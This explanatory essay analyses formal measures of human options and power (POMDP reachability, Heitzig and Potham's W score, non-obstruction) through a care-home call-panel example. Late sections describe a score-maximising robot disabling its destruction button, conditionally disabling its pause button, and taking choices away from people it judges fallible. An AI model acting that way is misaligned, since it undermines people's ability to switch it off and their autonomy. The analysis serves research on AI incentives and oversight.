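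The choice of cut-off can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the home offers to replace her panel with one that has only five outcomes, all of which she knows how to use, remembers and understands. The old panel is better by the first two cut-offs (8 and 6 against 5), and the new one is better by the other three. People who disagree about which panel is better could agree on every fact about the wiring and her mind. They would be making different value judgements about how much weight to give to what she might learn to use later, what she can do now, and what she can choose with a full understanding.

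Counting options appealed partly because it seemed to avoid such judgements. Garnett, in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, defends a plain count as the best way for liberals to remain neutral about what is valuable, against critics who say that even dividing liberties into separate items favours some values over others. Even if Garnett is right, a plain count is neutral only among the items it includes, and the cut-off determines which those are. Carter, who thinks freedom has value even when nobody can say what it will be used for, has a reason to set the cut-off low. A designer could also use two cut-offs, penalising a machine for removing any physically possible option, such as by cutting the wires behind blank buttons, and rewarding it for adding to what the person knows how to do, such as by labelling the buttons. The designer would still have to decide how to weigh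 preserving blank buttons against labelling them.

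## Counting only plans that a person's information allows

The most direct way to make a count of options depend on what a person knows is to keep reachability but maximize over fewer plans. For each outcome, a designer would compute the person's best chance of bringing it about with an information-limited policy, one that depends only on what she has observed. At the blank panel, this removes plans such as "if this is wiring 1, press the third button; if it is wiring 2, press the sixth", because she can't see which wiring she has. "Press the third button" remains, but it should count only in proportion to how often it would work across the wirings she considers possible.

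### One plan for every wiring

The usual model for this is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Like the earlier models, it has states, actions and transition probabilities, but the person doesn't see the state. After each action she receives an observation and uses it to update her belief about the state. Suppose she considers all 40,320 wirings equally likely and can press more than once. If she presses the first button and gets tea, only 5,040 wirings remain possible, and the chance that the third button calls the nurse rises from 1/8 to 1/7.

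Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, use the term *reachability value* for the best chance of reaching a target in such a model. For an outcome *g* and a belief *b*, it is

V(g) = max over information-limited policies π of Σ b(w) · P(g | w, π)

Here w stands for each state she considers possible (at the panel, each wiring), and P(g | w, π) is the chance that policy π brings about *g* if w is the true one. The physical version has the same ingredients in a different order:

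V_physical(g) = Σ b(w) · max over all policies π of P(g | w, π)

In the physical version, each wiring has its own best plan, so every outcome has a value of 1. In the information-limited version, the same plan must be used for all the wirings, although it can branch on what she observes. If she has one press and no labels, every outcome has a value of 1/8.

The designer still has to combine the eight chances into one count. Adding them gives 8 × 1/8 = 1 for the blank panel, the same as for a panel with a single labelled button, although only the labelled button lets her choose an outcome on purpose. Counting only the outcomes whose chance reaches some threshold is safer. For simplicity, the illustrations below set that threshold at certainty.

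To compute this, a machine needs information about what the person has seen, where else she could look, and what she considered likely beforehand. If she knows that most panels of this make have the nurse in the bottom right corner, her chance is better than 1/8. The machine doesn't need information about what she wants or usually does.

### Shredding the label sheet

Suppose there is a sheet beside the blank panel and she is allowed one press. If the sheet shows the wiring, "read the sheet, then press the button it gives for the nurse" is a single plan that works whatever the wiring is. So even before she reads the sheet, she has a plan for each of the eight outcomes that is certain to work.

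| Beside the blank panel | Physical options | Best chance of each outcome | Certain outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet with the full wiring | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Sheet that covers six of the buttons | 8 | 1 for six, 1/2 for two | 6 |
| Sheet with the panel's serial number | 8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Shredded sheet | 8 | 1/8 | 0 |

Shredding the full sheet leaves the physical count at eight, but the number of outcomes she can be certain of bringing about falls from eight to zero. Shredding the serial number changes neither count. This improves on adding beliefs to the state, where relative reachability penalised both losses equally. Nobody has to judge which knowledge is useful, because knowledge affects the second count only through the outcomes it lets her bring about.

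The count also falls when the machine does harm that it could undo. Relative reachability did not penalize a machine that peeled off the labels but kept a record of them. This count takes the maximum over *her* policies, so she loses all eight certain outcomes unless she can get the record.

An assistant choosing between labelling the buttons and wiring up a ninth would also choose the labels. A ninth blank button would do slight harm, because it would lower her chance of getting any particular original outcome from 1/8 to 1/9.

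### Learning by pressing buttons

Now suppose she can undo each press and try again. The button she wants is equally likely to be any of the eight she tries, so she needs 4.5 presses on average. If she has time for eight presses, she can be sure of reaching any of the eight outcomes without labels. If she has time for only three, her chance is 3/8.

Labels add much less value when a person loses little by experimenting. If each press multiplies the value of success by 0.99, an outcome is worth 0.99 with labels and about 0.96 without them, so a machine that shredded the sheet of labels would lose only about 3% of its score. That penalty seems fair for someone making tea but far too small for a nurse in an emergency, so the designer would have to set the discount or the number of presses to suit how long the person can wait.

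Experiments can also be dangerous. Suppose that one of the other seven buttons cuts the power for good. Whether she gets the nurse depends only on which of those two buttons she reaches first, so her chance is 1/2. With more such buttons, it falls further:

| Other buttons that end everything | Chance of finding the wanted one first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 |
| 7 | 1/8 |

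The last row is the original panel, where any press locks everything.

If one button is dangerous, the only outcome she can be sure of bringing about is the power cut, because she will reach it if she keeps pressing buttons. A red sticker on that button raises the number of certain outcomes from one to eight, because she can press it if she wants the power off and otherwise try the other seven safely. Given enough time, either this one warning or a way to restore the power would raise the count as much as labelling every button. Safe experimentation gives her more outcomes she can choose deliberately, so an assistant that used this count would have a reason to make it possible. The count doesn't include the nuisance she causes as she experiments, such as calling a nurse away from another patient while looking for the tea.

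All of this assumes she remembers what she has tried. Logicians often study *memoryless* strategies, which depend only on what the agent can observe now. If the panel looks the same after every undo, a memoryless strategy presses the same button every time, and her chance returns to 1/8. Choosing a button at random each time would eventually succeed, after eight presses on average. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* comments that researchers usually don't want to assume that agents forget what they did a few steps ago.

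### What the calculation costs

The calculation for the panel is easy because its buttons are interchangeable, but limiting the policies generally makes the calculation much harder. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) compared the two cases in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. When the agent sees the full state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. When the agent sees only part of the state and has a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A policy may need a separate instruction for every sequence of observations, and with two possible observations per step there are more than a billion sequences after 30 steps.

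This result is about exact solutions in the worst case, and it leaves open whether a program could get close to the right count for most real homes. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that considering only policies with a short description, which are also the ones a person could follow, changes the complexity class but leaves the problem hard. Even calculating exactly how well one given small policy performs is hard. Estimating it is much easier, because 10,000 simulated runs usually give a plan's chance of success to within about one percentage point. Finding the best plan to simulate is still difficult.

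Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that, when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can determine for every planning problem of this kind whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. Approximation doesn't solve this problem. As Fijalkow and colleagues explain, no algorithm can reliably distinguish reachability values above 2/3 from values below 1/3, even when the value is guaranteed to be one or the other.

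No general-purpose approximation can therefore come with a guarantee for every model, but a designer can avoid the problem in several ways:

- *Limit the time.* With a fixed number of steps, a computer can in principle try every policy.
- *Discount later success.* If γ is 0.99, anything that happens after 459 steps adds less than 0.01 to the value, so a program can ignore it. Madani and colleagues show that the exact threshold question remains undecidable with discounting, but an approximate value is usually enough.
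- *Count only certain outcomes.* An algorithm can determine whether some plan succeeds with probability 1, so it can count certain outcomes even where nobody could count the outcomes with a 95% chance.
- *Assume that hidden facts stay put.* Fijalkow and colleagues prove that a computer can approximate the value as closely as desired if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state.

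The panel meets the last condition, because its wiring never changes and the person at the panel never loses information about it. It is also *deterministic*, meaning that all her uncertainty comes from not knowing the wiring at the start. In such cases she can reach only finitely many beliefs, so exact calculation is possible, but the number of beliefs can be very large. By pressing and watching, she could reach 1,119,169 different beliefs about eight buttons, and a program that didn't use the symmetry would have to work through all of them.

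For less convenient models, some programs compute an upper and a lower bound on the value. Fijalkow and colleagues mention two, PRISM and Storm, whose bounds are always correct but may never meet.

### Checking whether a plan is sure to work

Logicians face a similar difficulty when they ask whether someone has a strategy that is guaranteed to succeed. They use *model checking*, in which a computer determines whether a statement is true of a given model. When the person has full information, the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the model. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the usual method for memoryless strategies with limited information. The program guesses a strategy that picks the same action in situations the person can't tell apart, deletes every transition the strategy would never use, and checks that all remaining paths satisfy the goal. Each check is quick,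 but there may be very many strategies to check. With eight actions and 20 situations that the person can tell apart, there are more than a billion billion.

*Fixpoint Approximation* avoids most of the guessing by computing two bounds. The upper bound assumes that the agent has full information, so if the goal is out of reach even then, the answer is no. The lower bound works backwards from the goal and counts a step only if one action works in all the states that the agent can't tell apart. If both bounds give the same answer, that answer is correct. In simplified bridge endings, exact checking took about 2.4 hours on a model with 310 states and failed to finish within 48 hours on models with about 12,600. Computing the bounds took about three minutes on models with more than half a million states, and the bounds matched in every case. When the player couldn't see the cards until the end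 of each trick, the bounds matched in 80% of the largest cases.

For the blank panel with one press, however, the upper bound is eight outcomes and the lower bound is zero. The upper bound equals the physical count, so it does not help in the case where labels matter most.

Another difficulty is that people seldom write out a model state by state. A house with 40 devices, each on or off, has more than a trillion states, though a description of it could fit on a page. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking memoryless strategies with limited information takes, in the worst case, more than polynomial time in the length of such a description. It also corrects an earlier result that had placed the problem in a lower complexity class. Researchers can still compute bounds, but the bridge experiments used explicit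 lists of states, and such a list for the house would be far too long.

If the agents remember everything, the problem can become undecidable even without probabilities. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) proves this using a team of two agents who see different things and have to coordinate. The proof doesn't apply to a person acting alone. It is more relevant to an assistant who knows the wiring and a person who knows what she wants, if they can't talk to each other. *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem becomes decidable again in some cases, including *hierarchical* ones, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees.

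### Planning from someone else's beliefs

A related technique considers one goal at a time and treats beliefs as either held or not held, without probabilities. Shvo and McIlraith (2019), in *Towards Empathetic Planning*, imagine Alice, who has panic disorder and agoraphobia. She walks to work because she fears crowded buses. An empty bus runs along a similar route, but she either doesn't know about it or believes it is always crowded.

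Their planner stores beliefs about the world, including beliefs about what Alice believes. To find the plans Alice could think of herself, such as walking, it uses *projection*, which takes every statement of the form "Alice believes that ..." and removes those words. It then plans using only the resulting statements. When the planner also uses its own knowledge, it finds the bus and can recommend it to her.

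The comparison could help an assistant decide what to tell someone. At the blank panel, projection gives no plan that is sure to call the nurse, but the assistant knows that pressing the third button will, so telling her which button to press would add an option. Counting all her options would require making this comparison for every outcome. Shvo and McIlraith also assume that the planner already has a good estimate of Alice's preferences, an estimate that counting options was supposed to make unnecessary.

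### A win she cannot find

Like the logics of ability, the information-limited count accounts for missing information but assumes that a person works out everything her information implies. If a label sheet covers seven of the eight buttons, the count treats the eighth outcome as certain too, because she could identify its button by elimination, which most people would manage.

The assumption fails for the first player in a game of Hex on a large board. A winning strategy exists, but nobody can state it. The maximum still includes it because she sees every stone, so her chance of winning comes out as 1. If someone wrote the strategy in a book and then shredded the only copy, her score wouldn't change, because the board shows everything the strategy depends on. But she would lose the ability to win on purpose, just as the person at the panel lost the ability to call the nurse when the label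 sheet was shredded.

The complexity results suggest that this isn't limited to board games. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that, with limited observations, there is most likely no efficient way to carry out the best policy step by step, even after unlimited preparation. The plan with the best chance in the formula may therefore be one that neither the person nor her assistant could follow. Shvo and McIlraith idealise in a similar way, since in their logic Alice believes whatever follows from her other beliefs. In practice, their planner would generate only the relevant consequences, but that limit is meant to keep the computation manageable, not to represent how far Alice's own reasoning would get.

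Allowing only short plans would exclude strategies that are too long to follow, but a short plan can still be hard to find. Near the end of a Hex game, a win may take only three moves, and a player who could easily make them may never see them. To account for that, a measure has to use a prediction of what she would do if she had the goal, instead of the best plan her information allows. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power does this.

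## Counting the goals a fallible person would reach

Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure in 2025 in which a machine predicts how a person would act for each goal she might have and estimates her chance of attaining it. The machine then combines these chances into a single score, W. They call the result "informationally and cognitively constrained" power.

### Predicting what she would do

A goal here is a set of states that would satisfy her, such as all the states in which the nurse has arrived. The machine doesn't need to know which goal she really has, but it does need a *human model*, meaning assumptions about what she believes and how she would act given each goal. The 2025 model mixes two kinds of behaviour:

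chance of an action = ν · (chance from habit) + (1 − ν) · (chance from imperfect choice)

A share ν of her behaviour comes from habit, such as reaching for the tea button every afternoon without thinking, or letting someone else go first out of politeness. The rest of the time, she compares her actions and tends to pick the ones that look better for her goal. Her probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is her estimate of the chance that the action will succeed. With β = 0 she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she chooses the action with the highest Q. With β = 3, she is about 20 times as likely to choose an action she thinks certain to succeed as one she thinks certain to fail.

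Q depends in turn on how she expects others to act. The model gives her fixed beliefs about how other people will behave, and these may be wrong. She expects the machine to act as badly as its commitments allow.

The machine then calculates V, the chance that she would really attain the goal if she behaved this way. For this step it uses its own plans and its own predictions of other people, so V can differ from what she expects. The score is

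W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals *g*, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1.

Because each V concerns one predicted policy, a program can estimate it by simulation without searching through every plan that her information allows. Much of the difficulty then lies in modelling the person. In Hex, a modelled person with a given β still responds to the true prospects of each move, which nobody can calculate exactly on a large board. Her errors are also random, whereas a real beginner may overlook the same kind of move every time. A designer could instead train a model on games that beginners have played. The version that Heitzig and Potham published in August 2026 allows this, because it accepts any model that predicts her behaviour for each goal. The 2025 model remains there as an example in an appendix.

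### What she has seen

The main equations from 2025 assume that everyone sees the whole state, so a person would know the wiring of the panel even if the buttons were blank. In a supplement, Heitzig and Potham drop this assumption. The person's actions then depend only on what she has observed, as with information-limited policies. If she makes no other mistakes, V is 1/8 for every outcome at the blank panel and 1 once she has read correct labels.

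These equations handle missing information but not false beliefs. They average over the states *she* considers possible, both to predict her choice and to calculate whether it succeeds. If she trusts a wrong label sheet, she is certain that the button marked "nurse" will call one, so the equations give a V of 1 and a score of 3 bits, even though she gets tea. The 2026 version can avoid this error because it takes a prediction of her behaviour as an input and calculates the result in the actual state. If the human model includes her trust in the sheet, V is 0 for every outcome.

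### A blind choice scores below no choice

Suppose the possible goals are the panel's eight outcomes, ζ is 2, and the person makes no mistakes except through ignorance. Heitzig and Potham give general scores for any number of outcomes, and applying them to the panel gives these values:

| Situation | Chance of each outcome if she wants it | Sum of squared chances | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the wiring | 1 for all eight | 8 | +3 bits |
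| The machine has already picked one outcome | 1 for that one, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0 bits |
| She presses a blank button at random | 1/8 for all eight | 1/8 | −3 bits |

The two rooms now differ by 6 bits. The exponent also makes the blank panel score lower than a panel with a single labelled button, which would be impossible with a plain sum of the chances.

A blind choice scores worse than no choice, even though she gets what she wants one time in eight in both cases if she is equally likely to want any of the eight outcomes. The difference is that she can plan on tea when tea is certain. Heitzig and Potham chose an exponent above 1 to give the machine a reason to reduce uncertainty. They want a person who can choose between two certain outcomes to count as more powerful than a person who can choose between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, the sums are 2 for the certain outcomes and 4 × (1/2)²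 = 1 for the coin tosses.

They prefer ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical: full control scores as far above 0 as pure chance scores below it. But symmetry is no independent reason to think that a random press is exactly as bad as full control is good. With ζ = 1.5, the person who guesses would score −1.5 bits.

The choice of goals matters because the machine acts on the score. With these goals, a machine that couldn't label the buttons would raise W by 3 bits by pressing one itself. Letting her choose gives a score above 0 only if she has more than about a 35% chance of getting the outcome she wants, since 8 × 0.35² is roughly 1.

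The 2026 version also requires every state, including the starting one, to belong to some possible goal, which keeps W from falling below 0. If "panel untouched" becomes a ninth goal and delays hardly matter, the three scores before anything happens are about 3.2, 1 and 0.2 bits, so a blind choice still scores lowest.

### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham chose much of the formula in 2025 because of the incentives it would give a machine, and in 2026 they derived it from a list of conditions that a score should meet.

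Every goal must count alike, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which of them scores higher. Conditions like these imply that the score depends on a sum with one term per goal. Multiplying all the chances by the same factor, as a delay might, must never reverse a comparison. Since some chances can be zero, each term must then be a power of the chance V, such as V² or V³. A preference for reliability requires the exponent to be greater than 1. If a person faces two independent situations at once, her score must equal the two separate scores added together, so the score is the logarithm of the sum over goals.

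The reliability condition is the easiest to dispute. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of getting the nurse when she wants the nurse and a 50% chance of getting tea when she wants tea. If someone rewired the panel to make the chances 10% for the nurse and 90% for tea, the sum of squares would rise from 0.5 to 0.82. A person with a heart condition would have good reason to object. Because the score treats every goal alike, it also depends on which goals are listed. If the list included forty kinds of tea, for example, tea would outweigh the nurse. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may appear in many more variants than others, which distorts the score.

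The derivation determines how to combine the chances, but it takes the human model that produces them as an input, and no condition requires that model to be accurate.

Both papers also combine different people's scores in a way that favours those with the least power. In the 2025 version, taking away one person's last choice between two options outweighs any gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit. But two other people's gains would outweigh that loss if each went from 1 bit to more than 2.

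### When more options make things worse

A machine that maximised empowerment would offer a person as many distinct options as it could. Heitzig and Potham show that a machine maximising W would stop at some point, because a fallible person makes more mistakes with a longer list. Suppose she chooses once from *k* correctly labelled options, each of which is certain to attain a different goal. Without habits, her chance of choosing the one she wants is

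V = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and W = log₂ k + ζ · log₂ V. As *k* grows, the first term rises and the second falls. The score is highest when *k* is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). The papers leave the formula in this general form. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, it gives a best menu of about 19 options:

| Options | Chance of choosing the one she wants | W | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.9 bits | 1 bit |
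| 8 | 74% | 2.1 bits | 3 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.4 bits | 10 bits |

With the supposedly best menu, she chooses wrongly almost half the time. Unless β is small, the best menu gives her a success rate of about (ζ − 1)/ζ, where ζ is the exponent, and this is one half when ζ is 2. That error rate may be tolerable for snacks but not for an emergency panel. With ζ = 10 and the same β, the best menu would have only two options.

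The formula also assumes that every extra option is equally distracting, but people can find one word among the tens of thousands in a dictionary because the words are in order. Arrangement matters even in the model. If the machine put 1,024 options behind ten questions with two answers each, W would be about 6.4 bits, ignoring the delay, compared with −1.4 bits for a single list. The machine would therefore have more reason to organise a long menu than to shorten it.

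Human error also gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who wants one of two tasks done and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If she doesn't confirm her order, the exchange starts again. When each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, the 2025 formula makes the robot ask for confirmation twice before obeying. The 2026 formula makes it ask once, because it also counts the delay in the first round. One confirmation raises her discounted chance of getting the right task from about 0.89 to 0.96.

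### Commitments and labelled buttons

A person can't plan around a machine if she doesn't know how it will respond to her. In a game in the 2025 supplement, Heitzig and Potham give her two buttons and a robot that can perform task A or task B. The robot can simply perform one of the tasks. It can commit to performing A if she presses the first button and B if she presses the second, or the reverse. Or it can say nothing and respond to her press according to a private plan.

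If the robot has made no commitment, she assumes the worst about either button. Both then look useless for either goal, so she picks one at random. If ζ is 2 and she makes no mistakes, the scores are:

- −1 bit if the robot responds to her press by a plan it has kept to itself
- 0 bits if it performs one task whatever she wants
- 1 bit if it makes a commitment that she knows about

The robot therefore commits itself, without having to guess which task she wants. By contrast, her empowerment could also be 1 bit with the private plan.

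They also prove a more general result for a single, perfectly rational person and a robot that can commit to any complete plan. If her goals don't concern the commitment itself, the robot loses nothing by committing at the start to the plan it would have followed anyway, and it usually gains. They note that a real plan may be too complicated to explain. With only a few buttons, the robot would choose the labels that together best cover the goals she might have.

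They made her pessimistic about the robot because pessimism rewards commitments, "not for realism". Part of the human model is therefore meant to shape the machine's behaviour rather than describe the person. In this game, though, she would also choose at random if she expected the average instead of the worst.

She can learn from a commitment how the robot will behave, but not how a panel that somebody else installed is wired. The main equations treat that wiring as something she already sees, so the robot has a reason to label the panel only in the version with limited observations.

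### Five runs in a gridworld

In the 2025 experiment, a locked door separated a simulated person from the square she wanted to reach. She couldn't open it, but a robot could fetch the key. The robot didn't know her destination, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned a model of how she would walk to each square, then used W to learn how to act. In all five training runs, it picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

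The last step is encouraging, because a robot that unlocked the door and stood in the doorway would have been no help. But the experiment didn't test human beliefs, because the simulated person could see the whole grid and the robot had nothing to tell her. A robot that counted the squares she could physically reach would also have had a reason to unlock the door and step aside. Five successful runs show that a program can learn from W in a small world, but not that W works better than a simpler count.

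Heitzig and Potham (2026) leave empirical tests and faster ways of estimating the score to a companion paper. They call an assessment with real people in large, safety-critical settings "crucially needed".

### Making no goal harder to reach

Since W adds up chances across goals, a machine can raise W while making some of those goals harder to attain. Turner has proposed a stricter standard called *non-obstruction*. A machine meets it for a given set of goals if people are at least as able to attain each goal with the machine on as with it off. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses this standard alongside conditions for keeping an AI system under human instruction.

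Like W, non-obstruction depends on what people would do. It uses a function that gives the plan a person would adopt for each goal, then compares how well that plan works with the machine on and off. A machine that peeled the labels off the panel would fail this test, because her chance of getting the nurse would drop from 1 to 1/8.

The two approaches give different results for the long menu. If a machine cut a list of 100 options to 19, W would rise from 1.5 to 2.4 bits, but her chance of getting each of the 81 removed outcomes would fall from 17% to zero. If those outcomes were in the set of goals, the machine would fail the test. It would also fail if it pressed the tea button at the blank panel for her, because she would lose her one-in-eight chance of getting the nurse.

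But a machine that left the blank panel as it was would pass, so non-obstruction protects what she can already do without giving the machine a reason to teach her anything. A single unusual goal can also block an improvement that nearly everyone would welcome. If the set included keeping the panel free of writing, the machine couldn't label the buttons. A designer could have the machine raise W within the limits of non-obstruction, but both would rely on the same predictions about people.

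### Not knowing, or not wanting

To compute W, the machine doesn't have to guess what a person wants, but it has to know what she *would* do for each thing she might want. Her behaviour reveals this only for goals she actually has. Someone who presses the tea button every day may know all eight labels and like tea, or she may know only that button and have to guess among the other seven if she wanted something else. With ζ = 2, W is 3 bits if she knows every label and about 0.2 bits if she knows only one, although her behaviour is the same in both cases.

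Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They explain behaviour with a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

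Conversely, they show that any planner that could produce the behaviour is compatible with it, given a suitable reward function. This matters more for W, because a human model is a planner. Heitzig and Potham don't need to know a person's reward function, but they can't identify her planner from her behaviour alone.

More observation doesn't solve the problem, because the proof holds even if the machine can already predict everything she does. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it either. One very simple explanation is that she values whatever she does and always does what she values most at that moment. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that explanations like this are simpler than any realistic account of human preferences and mistakes, and that every realistic account has a counterpart of similar complexity in which her preferences are reversed and she plans against them.

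A designer can still build a human model, but has to add assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative* assumptions, and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. For the panel, the designer could reasonably assume that an adult who can read and is looking at a clear label knows what it says. The machine could also ask her what the third button does, if the designer assumes she would answer honestly. An experimenter who pays people to produce a particular outcome assumes that they want the money.

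The same problem affects β. To find out how often someone makes mistakes, a machine has to know what she was trying to do. β is therefore hard to estimate without knowing her goals, which the measure was designed not to require.

### The cost of a wrong estimate

Heitzig and Potham suggest that if people typically make mistakes between 0.1% and 5% of the time, β should lie roughly between 3 and 7. This sounds like a narrow range, but the best menu grows exponentially with β. With ζ = 2, it has about 19 options if β is 3 and about 1,096 if β is 7. The menu formula gives these scores when the machine's estimate is right or wrong:

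| What the machine assumes and offers | W if her β is really 3 | W if her β is really 7 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 3, so 19 options | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| β = 7, so 1,096 options | −1.5 bits | 8.1 bits |

The mistake loses about 4 bits in either direction. An overestimate leaves her with an unmanageable list, but she can at least complain about it. An underestimate is harder to notice, because she never sees the options the machine left out and so can't show that she could have handled them. Heitzig and Potham suggest using a range of values for β instead of a single number, which would make the machine less confident but wouldn't identify the right value.

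They also worry that training could give the machine a "convenient" but inaccurate model of people. The machine might then overestimate how much power people have and score well without anyone being better off. They call for independent teams to look for failures of this kind.

A more accurate model would require more information about the person. Heitzig and Potham expect to take the list of possible *goals* mostly from statistics and language models, without personal data. Statistics can't reveal whether this particular resident has noticed the label on the sixth button, or has forgotten it since. To keep track of that, a machine would have to watch what she reads and test what she remembers. For β, they cite a study that classified people's mental workload from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, a 2025 paper about AI agents,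 warns that even recording behaviour in realistic settings can raise privacy concerns. <br>

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) recommends carefully controlling the records and removing sensitive details. That would be hard here, because the sensitive details include what she knows and forgets, which the machine needs to record.

A low estimate of someone's competence also gives the robot a reason to offer her fewer choices. Suppose she has to choose between two tasks, wants each equally often, and asks for the right one 65% of the time. With ζ = 2, the sum of squares is 2 × 0.65² = 0.845, so W is about −0.2 bits. If the robot ignores her and always performs task A, W is 0. The robot would therefore take the decision away from her, even though she would then get what she wanted 50% of the time instead of 65%. Letting her choose would give a higher W only if she were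 right more than about 71% of the time.

Heitzig and Potham accept some protective behaviour of this kind. In one of their 2025 examples, a robot can give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. If she has 100 other goals open to her and the robot cares about her long-term power, it gives her the pill only if her chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Few people would object to that, but the same calculation applies to anything that might reduce her options later, such as a motorbike or a resignation letter. Whether she gets it depends on what the robot predicts she would do with it.

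The robot's prediction of her behaviour can also determine whether she can switch it off. Heitzig and Potham find that a robot maximising their score would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently end its help. In one numerical example, the robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it on fewer than about one in eleven opportunities. A person who distrusted the robot would be more likely to press the button, so the robot would be more likely to disable it.

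## False beliefs, and raising the score by changing them

Suppose the factory swapped two of the panel's eight labels, so that the button marked "nurse" brings tea and the button marked "tea" calls a nurse. The person trusts the labels and can press only one button. She believes she has eight options, and all eight outcomes are physically possible, but only six of her intentions would succeed. If she makes no other mistakes and ζ is 2, her goal-attainment score, W, is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

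### What to count when she is wrong

A designer could choose between three rules for errors like this. The *belief rule* counts every outcome she is confident she can bring about, which gives eight. The *success rule* counts the outcomes she would get if she tried for them, which gives six. The *knowledge rule* counts an outcome only if she has a true belief about how to get it and good reasons for that belief. It also gives six here, because people normally have good reason to trust a factory's labels. The rules come apart in other cases:

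| Situation | Belief rule | Success rule | Knowledge rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels are the wrong way round | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Every label is one place off | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| A joker wrote the labels at random and happened to get them all right | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Two labels are the wrong way round, and a note warns her of this without saying which two | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| She no longer remembers the layout, but her hand still goes to the right button | 0 | 8 | 0 |

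The belief rule fails badly when every label is one place off, because it gives her the full count even though she never gets what she wants. It would also give a machine that maximised the score a reason to hide the note. After reading the note, she gives each label a 3/4 chance of being right. If W used her own probabilities, it would then drop from 3 bits to about 2.2, although she can do exactly what she could do before.

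The success rule gives the wrong result in the joker case, because the person has no better grounds for her choice than someone who guesses, and the joker's next set of labels would probably mislead her. A designer could average over all the labels the joker might have written, which would reduce the person's chance of getting each outcome to 1/8. But someone would have to decide that the joker's labels are the right set to average over, rather than all the labels people find on panels, most of which are correct.

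The knowledge rule doesn't handle the case of the woman who presses the right button by habit. Suppose she has lived with the panel for years and now has dementia. She says she has no idea which button calls the nurse, yet she calls one whenever she feels ill. The rule counts her as having no options, so a machine that used it could rearrange the buttons without lowering its score. The rule also gives the machine a reason to hide the note, since an honest warning takes away her confidence in the six correct labels.

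For someone who may need help tonight, the success rule's mistakes are the least serious. The 2026 version of W follows this rule if the human model includes her false beliefs. The 2025 equations for limited observation instead apply the belief rule to what she thinks the buttons do.

### Teaching, rewiring, removing and lying

Now suppose a robot maximises W under the success rule and finds the panel with the swapped labels. It could correct the two labels, or it could leave them alone and swap the wires behind the buttons. It could also take out both buttons. The table gives W for a person who makes no mistakes of her own, and for a more fallible person with β = 3, who picks the right one of eight correctly labelled buttons 74% of the time:

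| What the robot does | Physical options | W, no other mistakes | W, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2.6 bits | 1.7 bits |
| Corrects the two labels | 8 | 3 bits | 2.1 bits |
| Swaps the wires to match the labels | 8 | 3 bits | 2.1 bits |
| Removes the two buttons | 6 | 2.6 bits | 1.9 bits |

The robot can correct the labels so that her beliefs match the world, or rewire so that the world matches her beliefs. W is the same either way, apart from any difference in delay, so the robot would do whichever is quicker. If each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, it lowers W by about 0.03 bits, which is enough to break the tie.

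Rewiring is often a good solution. If she learned the labels by heart years ago, it saves her from relearning them. But it can harm someone else. A cleaner who has discovered that the "tea" button calls the nurse would lose two deliberate options, and the robot would account for this only if its model included the cleaner and what she knows.

A false belief can also be about more than one panel. If the person thinks the top left button calls the nurse in every room of the building, correcting her once helps her everywhere, while rewiring this panel helps her only in this room. A robot that modelled the other rooms would have a reason to teach her. If her mistake is only about this panel, modelling the other rooms doesn't give the robot that reason.

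Removing the two buttons does not raise W for the person who makes no mistakes of her own, but it does for the fallible person, because she has fewer buttons to press by accident. If the robot can't correct the labels or the wiring, removing the buttons is its best choice. She then can't get tea or a nurse from the panel, although she could have discovered the swap herself with a second press.

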